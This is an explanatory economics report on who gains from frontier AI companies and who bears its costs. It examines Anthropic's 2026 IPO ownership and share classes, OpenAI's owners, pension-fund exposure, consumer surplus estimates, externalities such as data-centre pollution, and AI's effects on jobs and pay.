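# Who Gains from Frontier AI and Who Pays for Its Risks

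## What is being compared when private AI gains are set against public costs?

Frontier AI companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Within a few years they have made founders, early employees and investors very rich. Over the same period, AI has put large new loads on electricity grids, unsettled other people's jobs and given criminals better tools. Many researchers think it has also created some chance of a national or global disaster. Critics summarize this as private gains at public cost.

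LeFlore (2026), in *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?*, argues that the profits from data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, go to shareholders and employees, while the costs fall on people who live nearby, customers who share the same electricity grid and taxpayers who subsidise construction. The economist Joseph Stiglitz made a similar complaint about banks after the rescues of the financial crisis, when he wrote of "socializing losses as we privatize gains". In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer quotes the passage to open an argument against any future rescue of AI companies.

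Paul Krugman has called AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs". Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that ordinary people already benefit substantially through construction jobs, public budgets and AI services. Part of this dispute is about facts, and part arises because "gains" and "costs" can each mean several things.

### Four kinds of gain

Profit is revenue minus expenses, so a company with high revenue may still make no profit. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and computing and infrastructure alone cost it 55 per cent of that, according to a Chinese-language article, 字母榜's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* (2026).

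A rise in share value is the increase in what owners could sell their shares for. This gain makes the news because founders' fortunes consist mostly of shares. A company can lose money every year and still make its founders billionaires, because buyers of its shares are paying for the profits they expect later. Adding those future profits to the rise in share value would therefore count them twice.

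Pay includes salaries, bonuses and share grants. Mena (2026), in *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind*, quotes the sociologist Manuel Pastor on "incredible concentrations of wealth" among founders and first employees. Pay also goes to the electricians and builders Smith has in mind. Not all of it is gain, because an electrician who would have earned almost as much on another site is better off only by the difference.

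Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot worth $70 a month to them has a surplus of $50. Users of the free version have a surplus too. Company accounts don't record these gains, so economists have to estimate them, usually by asking how much money people would want in return for giving the product up. The subscriber above would want $50, since giving up the chatbot also saves the $20. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, gave samples of US adults such choices and found an average of $124.50 a month but a median of only $11.40, which suggests that users' gains are very uneven as well. A business that buys AI gains in the same way when the work is worth more to it than the price.

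### Rent and normal return

Part of profit is the normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return an investor needs in order to invest at all. Economic rent is any return above what was needed to make someone invest or work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain that public finance economists care about this distinction because a government can in principle tax rent heavily without discouraging anybody, whereas a tax on the normal return leads people to invest less.

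Suppose an investor requires an average return of at least 10 per cent to put up $100 million for a year. If the investment is certain to pay back $125 million, then $10 million of the $25 million gain is normal return and $15 million is rent. The investor would still have gone ahead without the rent.

Now suppose the venture has a one in ten chance of succeeding and otherwise pays nothing. To be worth $110 million on average, it must pay $1.1 billion when it succeeds. Someone who looks only at the winner sees a $1 billion profit on a $100 million stake, but none of that profit is rent. If the winner paid $1.5 billion instead, $400 million of it would be rent.

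Korinek and Lockwood warn in general terms that a high realised return may be compensation for bearing risk. This is a particular problem for AI, because nobody knows how likely success was when the early investors bought in. If the odds were one in five, much of today's wealth is rent, but if they were one in a hundred, perhaps little of it is. People who buy shares after the price has risen have paid for the expected rent in advance and can expect only a normal return, while the sellers keep the rent. Pay can also contain rent. An engineer who would do the job for $400,000 and receives $2 million collects $1.6 million in rent.

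### Four kinds of cost

Preventing harm costs money before anything has gone wrong. Companies test their models and guard them against theft, and governments hire people who can check that work. Adjusting to change costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Workers lose income while they look for a new occupation, states pay for benefits and retraining, and utilities build power lines. Repair comes after the harm, when a hospital rebuilds its systems after a cyberattack or a person tries to get faked intimate pictures taken down.

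These costs interact. Spending more on prevention may lower the total, and a country whose costs are low now because it spends almost nothing on prevention may have to pay for more repairs later.

Living with a risk is also a cost, even if the harm never happens. It is the hardest cost to see because nobody is billed for it. If engineers find a crack in a dam, a house below it loses value that day, although the dam may hold for a century. The owner is poorer because buyers would now pay less for the house. People also buy insurance against such dangers and ask for higher wages in dangerous jobs. The simplest way to price a danger is to multiply the loss by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 trillion counts as a cost of $100 billion. For catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes deaths or damage on a national or global scale, this figure is probably too low, because most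 people would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin and because ordinary insurance works badly when the insurer and all its customers are hit at once.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point to two parts of this cost that appear sooner, the fear of disaster and society's response to that fear. They count both whether or not the disaster ever happens.

People lose something when they are exposed to a risk, even if the harm never happens. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still endangered everyone on the road, and drunk driving is illegal even without a crash. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes, which critics of the industry sometimes forget. A chance that AI will help to cure a disease is worth something before any cure exists, and it should be counted among the gains.

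### External cost, and who ends up poorer

An external cost, or externality, is a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), a primer from the International Monetary Fund, notes that economic decisions often affect people "not directly involved in the transactions". What a company itself pays is its private cost, and adding the external cost gives the social cost. A company that considers only its private cost will do too much of the activity.

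The Memphis data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are close to a textbook case of private gain at public cost, because neither the company nor its customers pay for the bad air. LeFlore describes dozens of gas turbines that power the data centres, most of which ran for about a year without air-quality permits, in an area that already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma.

Other losses are harder to classify. Mena reports that AI salaries have pushed up rents in San Francisco. The landlord gains what the tenant loses, so economists usually treat this as a transfer rather than an external cost. The tenant can complain that this is unfair, but the neighbour of the turbines can also complain of waste, because the company would have burned less gas, or cleaned it, had it been paying for the damage. In Faivre and Cen's view, AI taking over a worker's task is not in itself an externality,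 but the knock-on effects can be, for example when public budgets lose payroll tax just as more people need support.

Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up poorer because of a tax or cost, which can differ from who hands over the money. Say a company sells a chatbot for $20 a month and the government charges it an oversight fee of $2 per subscriber. If the company raises the price to $21.50, customers bear three quarters of the fee. The remaining 50 cents comes out of profit, or out of staff pay if the company hires fewer people and gives smaller raises.

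How the fee is split between an AI company and its customers depends on how easily the customers can switch to a rival. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied the card payments of 174 million consumers and found that people are very sensitive to price and care much more about having some AI service than about which one. This suggests that a fee on one company alone would fall mostly on its owners and staff, because its customers would leave if it raised its price. A fee on all the rivals would pass to customers much more easily, because they would have no cheaper service to switch to.

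A policy can succeed even when companies pass its cost on to customers. Faivre and Cen give the example of a tax on the electricity that AI uses. A developer could respond by designing models that give shorter answers, switching to methods that need less power, or charging customers more. The higher price also does some good, because people then use less of a service whose production harms others. But if the tax was meant to make shareholders pay, passing it on to customers defeats that aim.

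### The charge as three claims

"Private gains, public costs" contains three claims, which need different evidence.

- The gains are concentrated: a small number of people receive most of what AI yields.
- The costs fall on others: people who own little or nothing of the companies pay, and nobody compensates them.
- The split changes behaviour: because companies keep the gains and shed the costs, they take more risk than they otherwise would.

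Whether AI's gains are concentrated depends on which gain is measured. Gains in share value could be concentrated while consumer surplus is not. Concentration is also different from a divide between workers and owners. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to speed up the fall in the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, but warns that neither workers nor owners are a uniform group. A retired teacher with a pension fund owns a small part of the large technology companies, and some of those companies' employees are richer than most investors.

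Some of AI's costs plainly fall on others, but it is uncertain how large those costs are and how much the same people benefit from AI. For example, a household with a higher electricity bill may also use a chatbot it values.

The claim about behaviour has the largest consequences for safety, and there are good reasons to expect it to be true. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a *Delphi* survey of 272 experts, meaning that they answered in rounds and saw the group's answers in between. It describes a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. These arguments are about incentives, though, and do not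 show how companies behave.

A company's behaviour also depends on what its next decision will cost it, and only loosely on how total gains and costs are divided. If a company gave half its shares to the public, its gains would be far less concentrated, but its managers would have the same reasons to hurry. A company with a single owner would not have those reasons if it were able and obliged to pay for every harm it caused, even if the owner became very rich.

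The main counter-claim is that most of the benefit of a new technology goes to its users. ITIF, a Washington think tank, defends high profits in *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, which cites the best-known figure, the Yale economist William Nordhaus's calculation that innovators capture about 2.2 per cent of the social surplus from their innovations. Rivals copy the idea and prices fall, which passes the gains to customers. Egan and colleagues expect something similar for consumer AI unless one company pulls well ahead in quality.

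This is a serious objection to the claim that the gains are concentrated. If innovators captured the same 2.2 per cent of the gains from AI, a technology worth $10 trillion would leave them $220 billion. That is enough to make a small group enormously rich, but they would not have taken most of the benefit. The objection does not affect the other two claims, because the 2.2 per cent figure describes how gains are divided and does not measure harm. Large gains for users do not compensate a neighbour with asthma or give a developer a reason to test a model for longer.

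### Forecasts, probabilities and places

Comparisons of private gains with public costs can go wrong by treating share values as money already earned. On 29 October 2026 Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, lost more than $500 billion of market value, 字母榜 reports, although its cloud revenue had just more than doubled. No user was worse off and no public cost had changed, yet a comparison based on share values would have given very different results on the 28th and the 30th. Share prices are still useful because they show what investors expect, but investors "can be spectacularly wrong", as Yellowstone Public Radio's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) notes.

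The public costs are also forecasts, and much rougher ones. The Delphi experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent for five of the risks and above 5 per cent for all 24. Their judgments agreed with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. For a loss of $10 trillion, a 10 per cent probability gives an expected cost of $1 trillion, while a 1 per cent probability gives $100 billion. People with money at stake correct a share price every day, but estimates of catastrophic risk have no such check, so a single figure for "the cost of AI risk" deserves more suspicion than a company's market value.

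The gains and costs also come in different decades. Shareholders can sell today, while a catastrophe might come in fifty years and harm people not yet born. To compare the two, economists discount the later loss, and the result depends heavily on the rate. A loss of $1 trillion fifty years from now counts as about $140 billion today at a rate of 4 per cent a year, and about $610 billion at 1 per cent. Economists have long argued over the right rate, partly because it is an ethical question about how much future people matter.

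The last difficulty is that gains and costs can fall in different countries. According to Mena, companies in San Francisco receive nearly two thirds of the world's AI funding. An AI-assisted cyberattack can hit a hospital in any country, including those with no AI company to tax and few citizens who own shares in one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured benefits to US adults only. An author who compares American gains with worldwide risks, or benefits to users worldwide with American electricity bills, can reach almost any conclusion.

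## Who owns the gains of the frontier AI companies?

The rise in share value is the easiest of AI's private gains to trace, and Anthropic is the best place to trace it. A company making its first sale of shares to the public, an initial public offering (IPO), must publish a prospectus, a legal document describing its owners, accounts and risks. Anthropic first filed its prospectus in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

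Anthropic and its seven founders sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The founders received about $2 billion of that by selling about 3.4 million shares each, and the company received the rest. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale.

The buyers paid full price, so the gains went to those who held shares before the price rose. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026. Shares bought in March 2025 had risen almost fifteenfold by the offering.

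### Who holds the shares

The table values each holding at the $83 offer price. Most of the share counts come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that worked through the final prospectus. The founders' holdings, which include a few options, come from Financial Express, and the staff awards come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The percentages are shares of the 13.22 billion in issue after the offering, before the banks exercised an option on 147 million more. The last row covers the shares not counted in the other rows.

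| Holder | Issued shares | Part of the company | Value at $83 | Further claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion | Notes convertible into 1.55 billion shares ($128 billion) |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion | |
| Seven founders | 1.67 billion | 12.7% | $139 billion | |
| Buyers in the public offering | 0.98 billion | 7.4% | $81 billion | |
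| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | 6.4% | $70 billion | More shares, at the board's choice, if the price rises |
| Six other suppliers | 0.19 billion | 1.5% | $16 billion | |
| Venture funds, other private investors and staff who already own shares | 5.8 billion | 44% | $483 billion | Staff options and stock units over 2.8 billion shares ($232 billion) |

Anthropic's two largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, sell rival AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, calculates that together they have invested roughly $51 billion, including Google's part of the private sale, and have a paper gain of about $260 billion. That gain belongs to the shareholders of Amazon and of Google's parent, Alphabet.

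Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion the day after the listing, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By 4 December the shares were about 45 per cent above the offer price, which made each stake worth nearly $29 billion.

More than 400 venture investors own part of Anthropic, and no venture firm has more than 5 per cent. Their returns depend heavily on when they bought. Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and holds a stake worth over $26 billion, about four times as much. Sound Ventures invested $435 million and holds a stake worth about $7 billion, sixteen times as much.

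Small investors were the last to buy in, and they paid the full offer price. Up to a fifth of the public offering, or at most 1.5 per cent of the company, was set aside for them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), an unsympathetic account of the deal.

### Why Anthropic was worth both $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion

On the day of the listing, some newspapers valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion and others at $1.5 trillion, and both figures were right. The lower figure is the 13.22 billion issued shares multiplied by $83 a share. The higher one uses the "fully diluted" count of about 18.14 billion shares, which includes those that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The 4.9 billion extra shares are worth over $400 billion, and most of them will go to Amazon and Anthropic's staff.

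Staff hold stock options and restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company granted it. Options granted through 2023 have an average price of 52 cents, so an employee with an option at that price gains $82.48 when the share is worth $83. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share, which the employee receives after staying for an agreed time. Staff have options on 1.77 billion shares and units for 1.03 billion. The fully diluted count includes only about 1.71 billion shares for the options, because it assumes that the company uses the money staff pay for their shares to buy shares back.

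Amazon's claim comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon lent $6.2 billion, convertible at about $3.37 a share, so the notes cover 1.84 billion shares worth about $153 billion at the offer price. Anthropic issued only 0.29 billion of those shares at the listing, because a cap on Amazon's ownership limits how much can convert at once. If the rest converted and nothing else changed, Amazon would own 23.6 per cent of Anthropic.

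The remaining 0.6 billion or so shares in the gap include those Anthropic owes charities to match staff donations and those it has held back from acquisitions. Freedom Bunker reaches nearly the same total by leaving out Amazon's notes and adding 2.05 billion shares reserved for future staff awards. The difference matters here because those reserved shares are not yet anyone's wealth. Cape Fear Advisors' version is more convincing because it adds up the prospectus's own table.

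Dilution moves value from one owner to another. Somebody with 1 per cent of the issued shares will have only about 0.73 per cent once all the promised shares have been issued. Counting those shares, Amazon has about 19 per cent, staff awards make up about 15 per cent, Google has 10 per cent and the founders have 9 per cent. Staff as a group hold more than the founders, though the founders still have by far the largest individual fortunes.

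### How staff wealth divides

EconoTimes divides the $232.5 billion of staff awards by about 5,300 employees and gets an average of $43.9 million each. That average is a poor guide because it doesn't subtract the few billion dollars that option holders must pay for their shares, or exclude awards that belong to people who have left. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, when the shares were worth less, and could have exercised options accounting for $73 billion of that immediately. They would lose much of the rest if they left early.

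Anthropic's filing gives no breakdown by employee, so outsiders have had to estimate it. In Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, puts about 5,100 employees above $1 million, 2,800 above $10 million and nearly 600 above $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) puts at least 400 in the top group. But Sacra, a research firm, finds only about 2,800 current and former employees with $1 million or more, counting only equity they have already earned, before tax.

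How much employees gain depends mainly on when they joined. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so most current staff arrived after the shares had become much more expensive. Hill's chief executive expects people who joined early in very junior jobs to do better than senior people who joined just before the listing. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, plus a large amount of equity. If an applicant would have taken the job for the salary alone, all of the equity was economic rent. However, some early staff turned down safer jobs for shares that might have ended up worthless, and part of their gains is payment for that risk.

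### Money without votes, and votes without money

Ownership normally gives a shareholder a part of the profits and a vote. Anthropic has separated the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of the prospectus, describes five classes of common stock:

- Class A, which the public bought, has a claim on profits and one vote per share.
- Class N, which Amazon, Google and the suppliers hold, has the same claim on profits and, with minor legal exceptions, no vote.
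- Class F is a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits. It belongs to a company that the seven founders own together.
- Class T gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to choose most of the directors. It has no claim on profits either.
- Class E lets employees vote on a few matters and has no claim on profits.

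Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide an ordinary question. Each also has about 1.6 per cent of the general vote through their own Class A shares. Together the founders control roughly 61 per cent of that vote with under 13 per cent of the issued shares.

Their power over the board is smaller. The general vote fills three of the seven seats and the trust fills the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

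Amazon and Google have 28 per cent of Anthropic's issued shares but no say in general votes. They have other influence because they rent computers to Anthropic and resell its models. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not, though this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

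Anthropic's founders can keep their control of the company after parting with most of their shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of the stock held at the listing before losing a vote in the Class F share. The people who decide how fast Anthropic moves could therefore end up with little of their money in its shares. That would weaken their financial reason to hurry, but they would also lose less if a disaster wiped out the company's value.

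### OpenAI's owners

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation owns a large stake and controls the company. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of the new business and the right to appoint its board. Microsoft, an early backer, had about 27 per cent. Current and former staff and other investors shared the remaining 47 per cent. By the end of that year, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had about 11 per cent. Later sales of new shares reduce these percentages for anyone who does not buy more.

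On paper, the foundation's stake makes the split between private and public gain less stark than at Anthropic. Its 26 per cent was worth about $130 billion at the time, and a charity must use its assets for its stated purposes. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has a proportionally much smaller stake, and a wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary holds the fund's shares. Anthropic's board can add up to 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time the share price rises by another 50 per cent.

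OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so estimates of its owners' wealth depend on the prices a few investors pay in private funding rounds. Those prices are weaker evidence of the company's value than prices set by daily trading.

### Operating losses and the revenue of suppliers

Neither company's owners have grown rich from profits. Anthropic's operating costs exceeded its revenue by $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The loss has since narrowed sharply, to about 4 cents per dollar of revenue over the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of that year, then lost $567 million in the third on revenue of $16.96 billion.

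OpenAI is further from breaking even. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* shows that most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 is bookkeeping. Anthropic records its convertible notes as a debt at their current value. When its shares rise, the notes become more valuable and the recorded debt grows. Accounting rules treat the increase as a loss, though no cash leaves the company. The lender, which is largely Amazon, gains what the other shareholders give up through the notes.

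thezvi goes further and calls Anthropic profitable, because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half. The two descriptions are compatible. Some expenses, such as awards of shares to staff, count towards an operating loss without costing any cash. Anthropic had also raised about $141 billion since its founding and still had about $131 billion of cash and short-term investments in June, so it has hardly touched its investors' money.

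Customers' money has gone largely to suppliers. Freedom Bunker puts computing and infrastructure at 58 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or nearly $10 billion, up from 48 per cent in the second quarter. Anthropic also sells about 44 per cent of its services through the online marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep a fee on each sale.

Anthropic's promised payments are larger still. It has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It will also pay the chip company Broadcom about $125 billion in rent over five years, and it owes Microsoft at least $47 billion. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion, of which about $71 billion is due in the year after September 2026, more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate.

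The suppliers have to pay for their own buildings, electricity and chips out of this money, but they get paid before Anthropic's shareholders see any profit, and some of them gain from both sales and shares. Freedom Bunker calls the $26 billion private sale circular because the buyers will get the money back as orders. This is partly right, since a supplier that pays $1 billion for shares and then earns a margin on $1 billion of orders has bought its shares at a discount. Zinner adds that $12.5 billion of the $26 billion was financing that Google and AMD, another chip company, had already promised. But public investors bought many more shares at the same $83 price, so the suppliers did not set the price alone.

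### Pension funds and other indirect owners

Millions of people own small stakes in AI companies without having chosen to. Venture firms often invest for university endowments and pension funds, and Marketplace's *Who will score big from Anthropic's IPO?* also lists foreign governments' investment funds among Anthropic's major owners. Far larger holdings are in companies that were already on the stock market. The Equable Institute, which studies American pensions, estimated that state and local pension funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies on 30 June 2026. John (2026), in *There is no escaping*, puts this at 9 to 11 per cent of the funds' total assets.

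Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms' AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions'* attributes the same total to the 25 largest funds only. The percentages fit John's version better, because they are correct only if the total is divided by the assets of all state and local funds. The label "AI-related" is also loose, since the fifteen companies that account for about 85 per cent of the holdings include Apple, Tesla and Intel, which have many other sources of income. The funds own these shares mostly because they track broad market indexes.

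Only part of the value of these holdings is gain, because the funds paid for the shares. At the offer price, seven founders' shares in one company were worth about a fifth to a quarter of what all US state and local pension funds combined had in AI-related companies.

Most pension schemes for teachers and police officers promise an income based on salary and years of service, so these pensions do not usually rise with the stock market. If the fund's shares do well, the state or city can pay less into the fund, and if they do badly, it must pay more. Anthony Randazzo, who directs the Equable Institute, told John that a lasting fall in AI shares would first hurt taxpayers and public services such as schools. Nvidia, the chipmaker that is the funds' largest AI holding, lost 47.5 per cent of its value between 6 October and 20 November. A stake of about $11 billion held by CalPERS, the Californian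 public employees' fund, would have shrunk to $5.8 billion. Nvidia is only about 2.5 per cent of the average fund, but other technology shares tend to fall with it.

So pension funds spread AI's gains beyond the rich, mainly to taxpayers, and they spread the losses the same way. They may share out both more widely than anything short of a government stake in the companies. Shares that people own themselves are much more concentrated. According to Federal Reserve statistics for 2025, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of household-held shares, and the poorest half own about 1 per cent.

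Amazon and Google gained $260 billion on Anthropic. If American households owned all the shares in both companies, in the usual proportions, the poorest half would receive 1 per cent of that gain, or about $2.6 billion. That is roughly $40 for each of about 66 million households.

### The founders' pledges

All seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. At the offer price, the pledges would total about $111 billion and leave each founder with around $4 billion in equity, plus the roughly $280 million each received from selling shares in the offering. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the commitments are voluntary and not legally binding.

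If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, most of the largest personal fortunes at the company will go to other people. The founders would still choose the causes, and people who bear the costs of AI would have no claim on the money. American tax law also subsidises such gifts. Donors of shares that have risen in value generally avoid the capital gains tax they would owe on a sale, and can deduct some or all of the gift from their taxable income.

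Staff giving is further along, because Anthropic matches it. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of the shares they have earned, and the company gives three shares for each one. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter to match shares that employees had donated in August.

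At least one founder has begun to give shares away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose assets the donor no longer owns. The shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price, roughly 2 per cent of what he still holds, and he can still vote them.

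## How much of the gain reaches workers and customers?

Economists have to use surveys and payroll data to estimate what AI is worth to the people who use it and what it has done to jobs and pay. No document records either of these the way Anthropic's prospectus records what its shareholders own.

### What users gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that chatbots are worth an average of $124.50 a month to their users. They asked each user whether they would give up every AI chatbot for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Fewer people refuse as the offer rises, and a curve fitted to the refusals shows the share of users who value chatbots at more than any given amount. The median is the offer that half of users would accept, and the average is the area under the curve. Multiplying that average by 115 million American users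 aged 18 to 64, and by twelve months, gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year.

The estimate rose from its March 2026 level to $183 billion by July, 58 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' tracker. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users. Late adopters probably value chatbots less than early ones did, which would lower the average even if existing users valued them as much as before.

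The estimate could be too high, because respondents answered a hypothetical question and people do not always act as they say they would. Some of the value also comes from keeping up with other users. A student might want $200 to go without a chatbot while the rest of the class keeps theirs, but far less if the whole class gave them up together. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out everyone over 64 and counts no valuation above $500, although about 12 per cent of users refused even that amount.

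Those 12 per cent of users, counted at $500 each, account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, or about half of the measured benefit. How often people use AI matters most. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Valuations were only weakly related to income and had no clear link with a college degree. Share ownership follows a very different pattern, with the richest tenth of households holding close to nine tenths of shares.

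Users also appear to gain much more than they pay. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes two of the researchers, who compared a surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with about $7 billion in American revenue from the AI services of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. For 2026 the team compared its $172 billion estimate with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14 billion the year before. But AI companies now get much of their income from businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the survey did not ask business customers how much money they would accept to give up AI. The figures therefore support the claim that households get a good deal, but they do not show how AI companies and all their customers divide the gains.

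### Why innovators usually keep so little

Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 per cent is based on a simple account of how profits from an innovation fade. A new process lowers the cost of making something, and the innovator can at first keep part of the saving by charging only a little less than before. Then rivals copy the process, the price falls towards the new cost and the extra profit disappears. Nordhaus looked at how prices and profits moved as productivity grew in the American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the saving at first and that this profit shrank by about 20 per cent a year.

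If a process saves $100 every year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After sixteen years, the innovator has kept about $34 of the $1,600 saved, or 2.1 per cent. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a "miniscule fraction" of the social return. Both results are economy-wide averages that include many innovations anybody could copy.

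AI companies may be harder to copy. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) points out that an AI model is expensive to develop and cheap to replicate. One company can serve millions of people with the same model, while a newcomer must pay the full cost of training before its first sale. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) adds that a company with its own cloud business can reserve scarce chips for itself and build its model into software that customers already use. If this leaves only two or three suppliers, their extra profits could last much longer than Nordhaus's average.

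The same cost structure can also make competition fierce. Once a model exists, any price above the cost of running it brings in money, so rivals have a strong reason to undercut each other, and Egan and colleagues found that consumers switch easily. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit prices. A company with a closed model can charge extra only for being better than the free alternative, and closed models are now only months ahead. Marciniak accepts that open models lower the barriers to entry but notes that their users still depend on advanced chips and large clouds. Even if models become cheap, chipmakers and cloud companies could therefore keep part of the saving.

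Share prices give a rough test of whether Nordhaus's figure applies to AI. The offer price valued Anthropic's issued shares at $1.1 trillion, and investors had put in roughly $260 billion, including the offering. If the other $840 billion is the present value of the extra profit investors expect, and Anthropic keeps Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent of the value it creates, that value would have to be about $38 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Anthropic may create that much over the coming decades. If not, investors either expect it to keep a far larger portion than past innovators did or have paid too much. In the first case, customers would do worse out of AI than Nordhaus's figure suggests.

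### How AI raises and lowers pay

If ten people at a company answer 1,000 customer questions a day and a new AI system handles 400 of those on its own, six people can answer the rest. If nothing else changes, the company no longer needs the other four. Those four then compete for similar jobs elsewhere, which holds down pay there too.

But each answer now costs less. The company might keep its helpline open at night or offer support to customers who had none. If the number of questions grows to 1,700 a day and the AI system still answers 40 per cent, about 1,000 are left for people and the company needs ten workers again. Whether demand grows that much depends on the service. People may want far more software if it gets cheaper, but they will not file more tax returns.

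AI can also help the workers who remain. Marciniak reviews a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which those with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour. Beginners improved most, while the best agents gained little speed and sometimes gave slightly worse answers. A more productive agent is worth more to an employer, but if beginners can do nearly as well as veterans, the employer has less reason to pay veterans a premium.

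AI also creates new tasks, such as checking the system's answers or writing the guidance it follows. In past waves of automation, new work eventually absorbed many displaced workers, though in the early factories pay lagged behind output for decades. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that the US economy will create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it also estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) will have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

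*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a bleaker theory. It argues that the price of any work whose quality a machine can measure will fall towards the cost of computing, however much training the work once required. High pay would go to people who can check what AI produces and accept liability for it. The paper also argues that people learn to check work by first doing routine work, so companies that stop hiring beginners save money now but leave the economy short of experts later. RAND's *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026) provides some evidence for this part of the theory. It includes interviews about medical coding, the job of turning patients' records into billing codes, where AI has taken over the simpler cases on which new coders used to learn.

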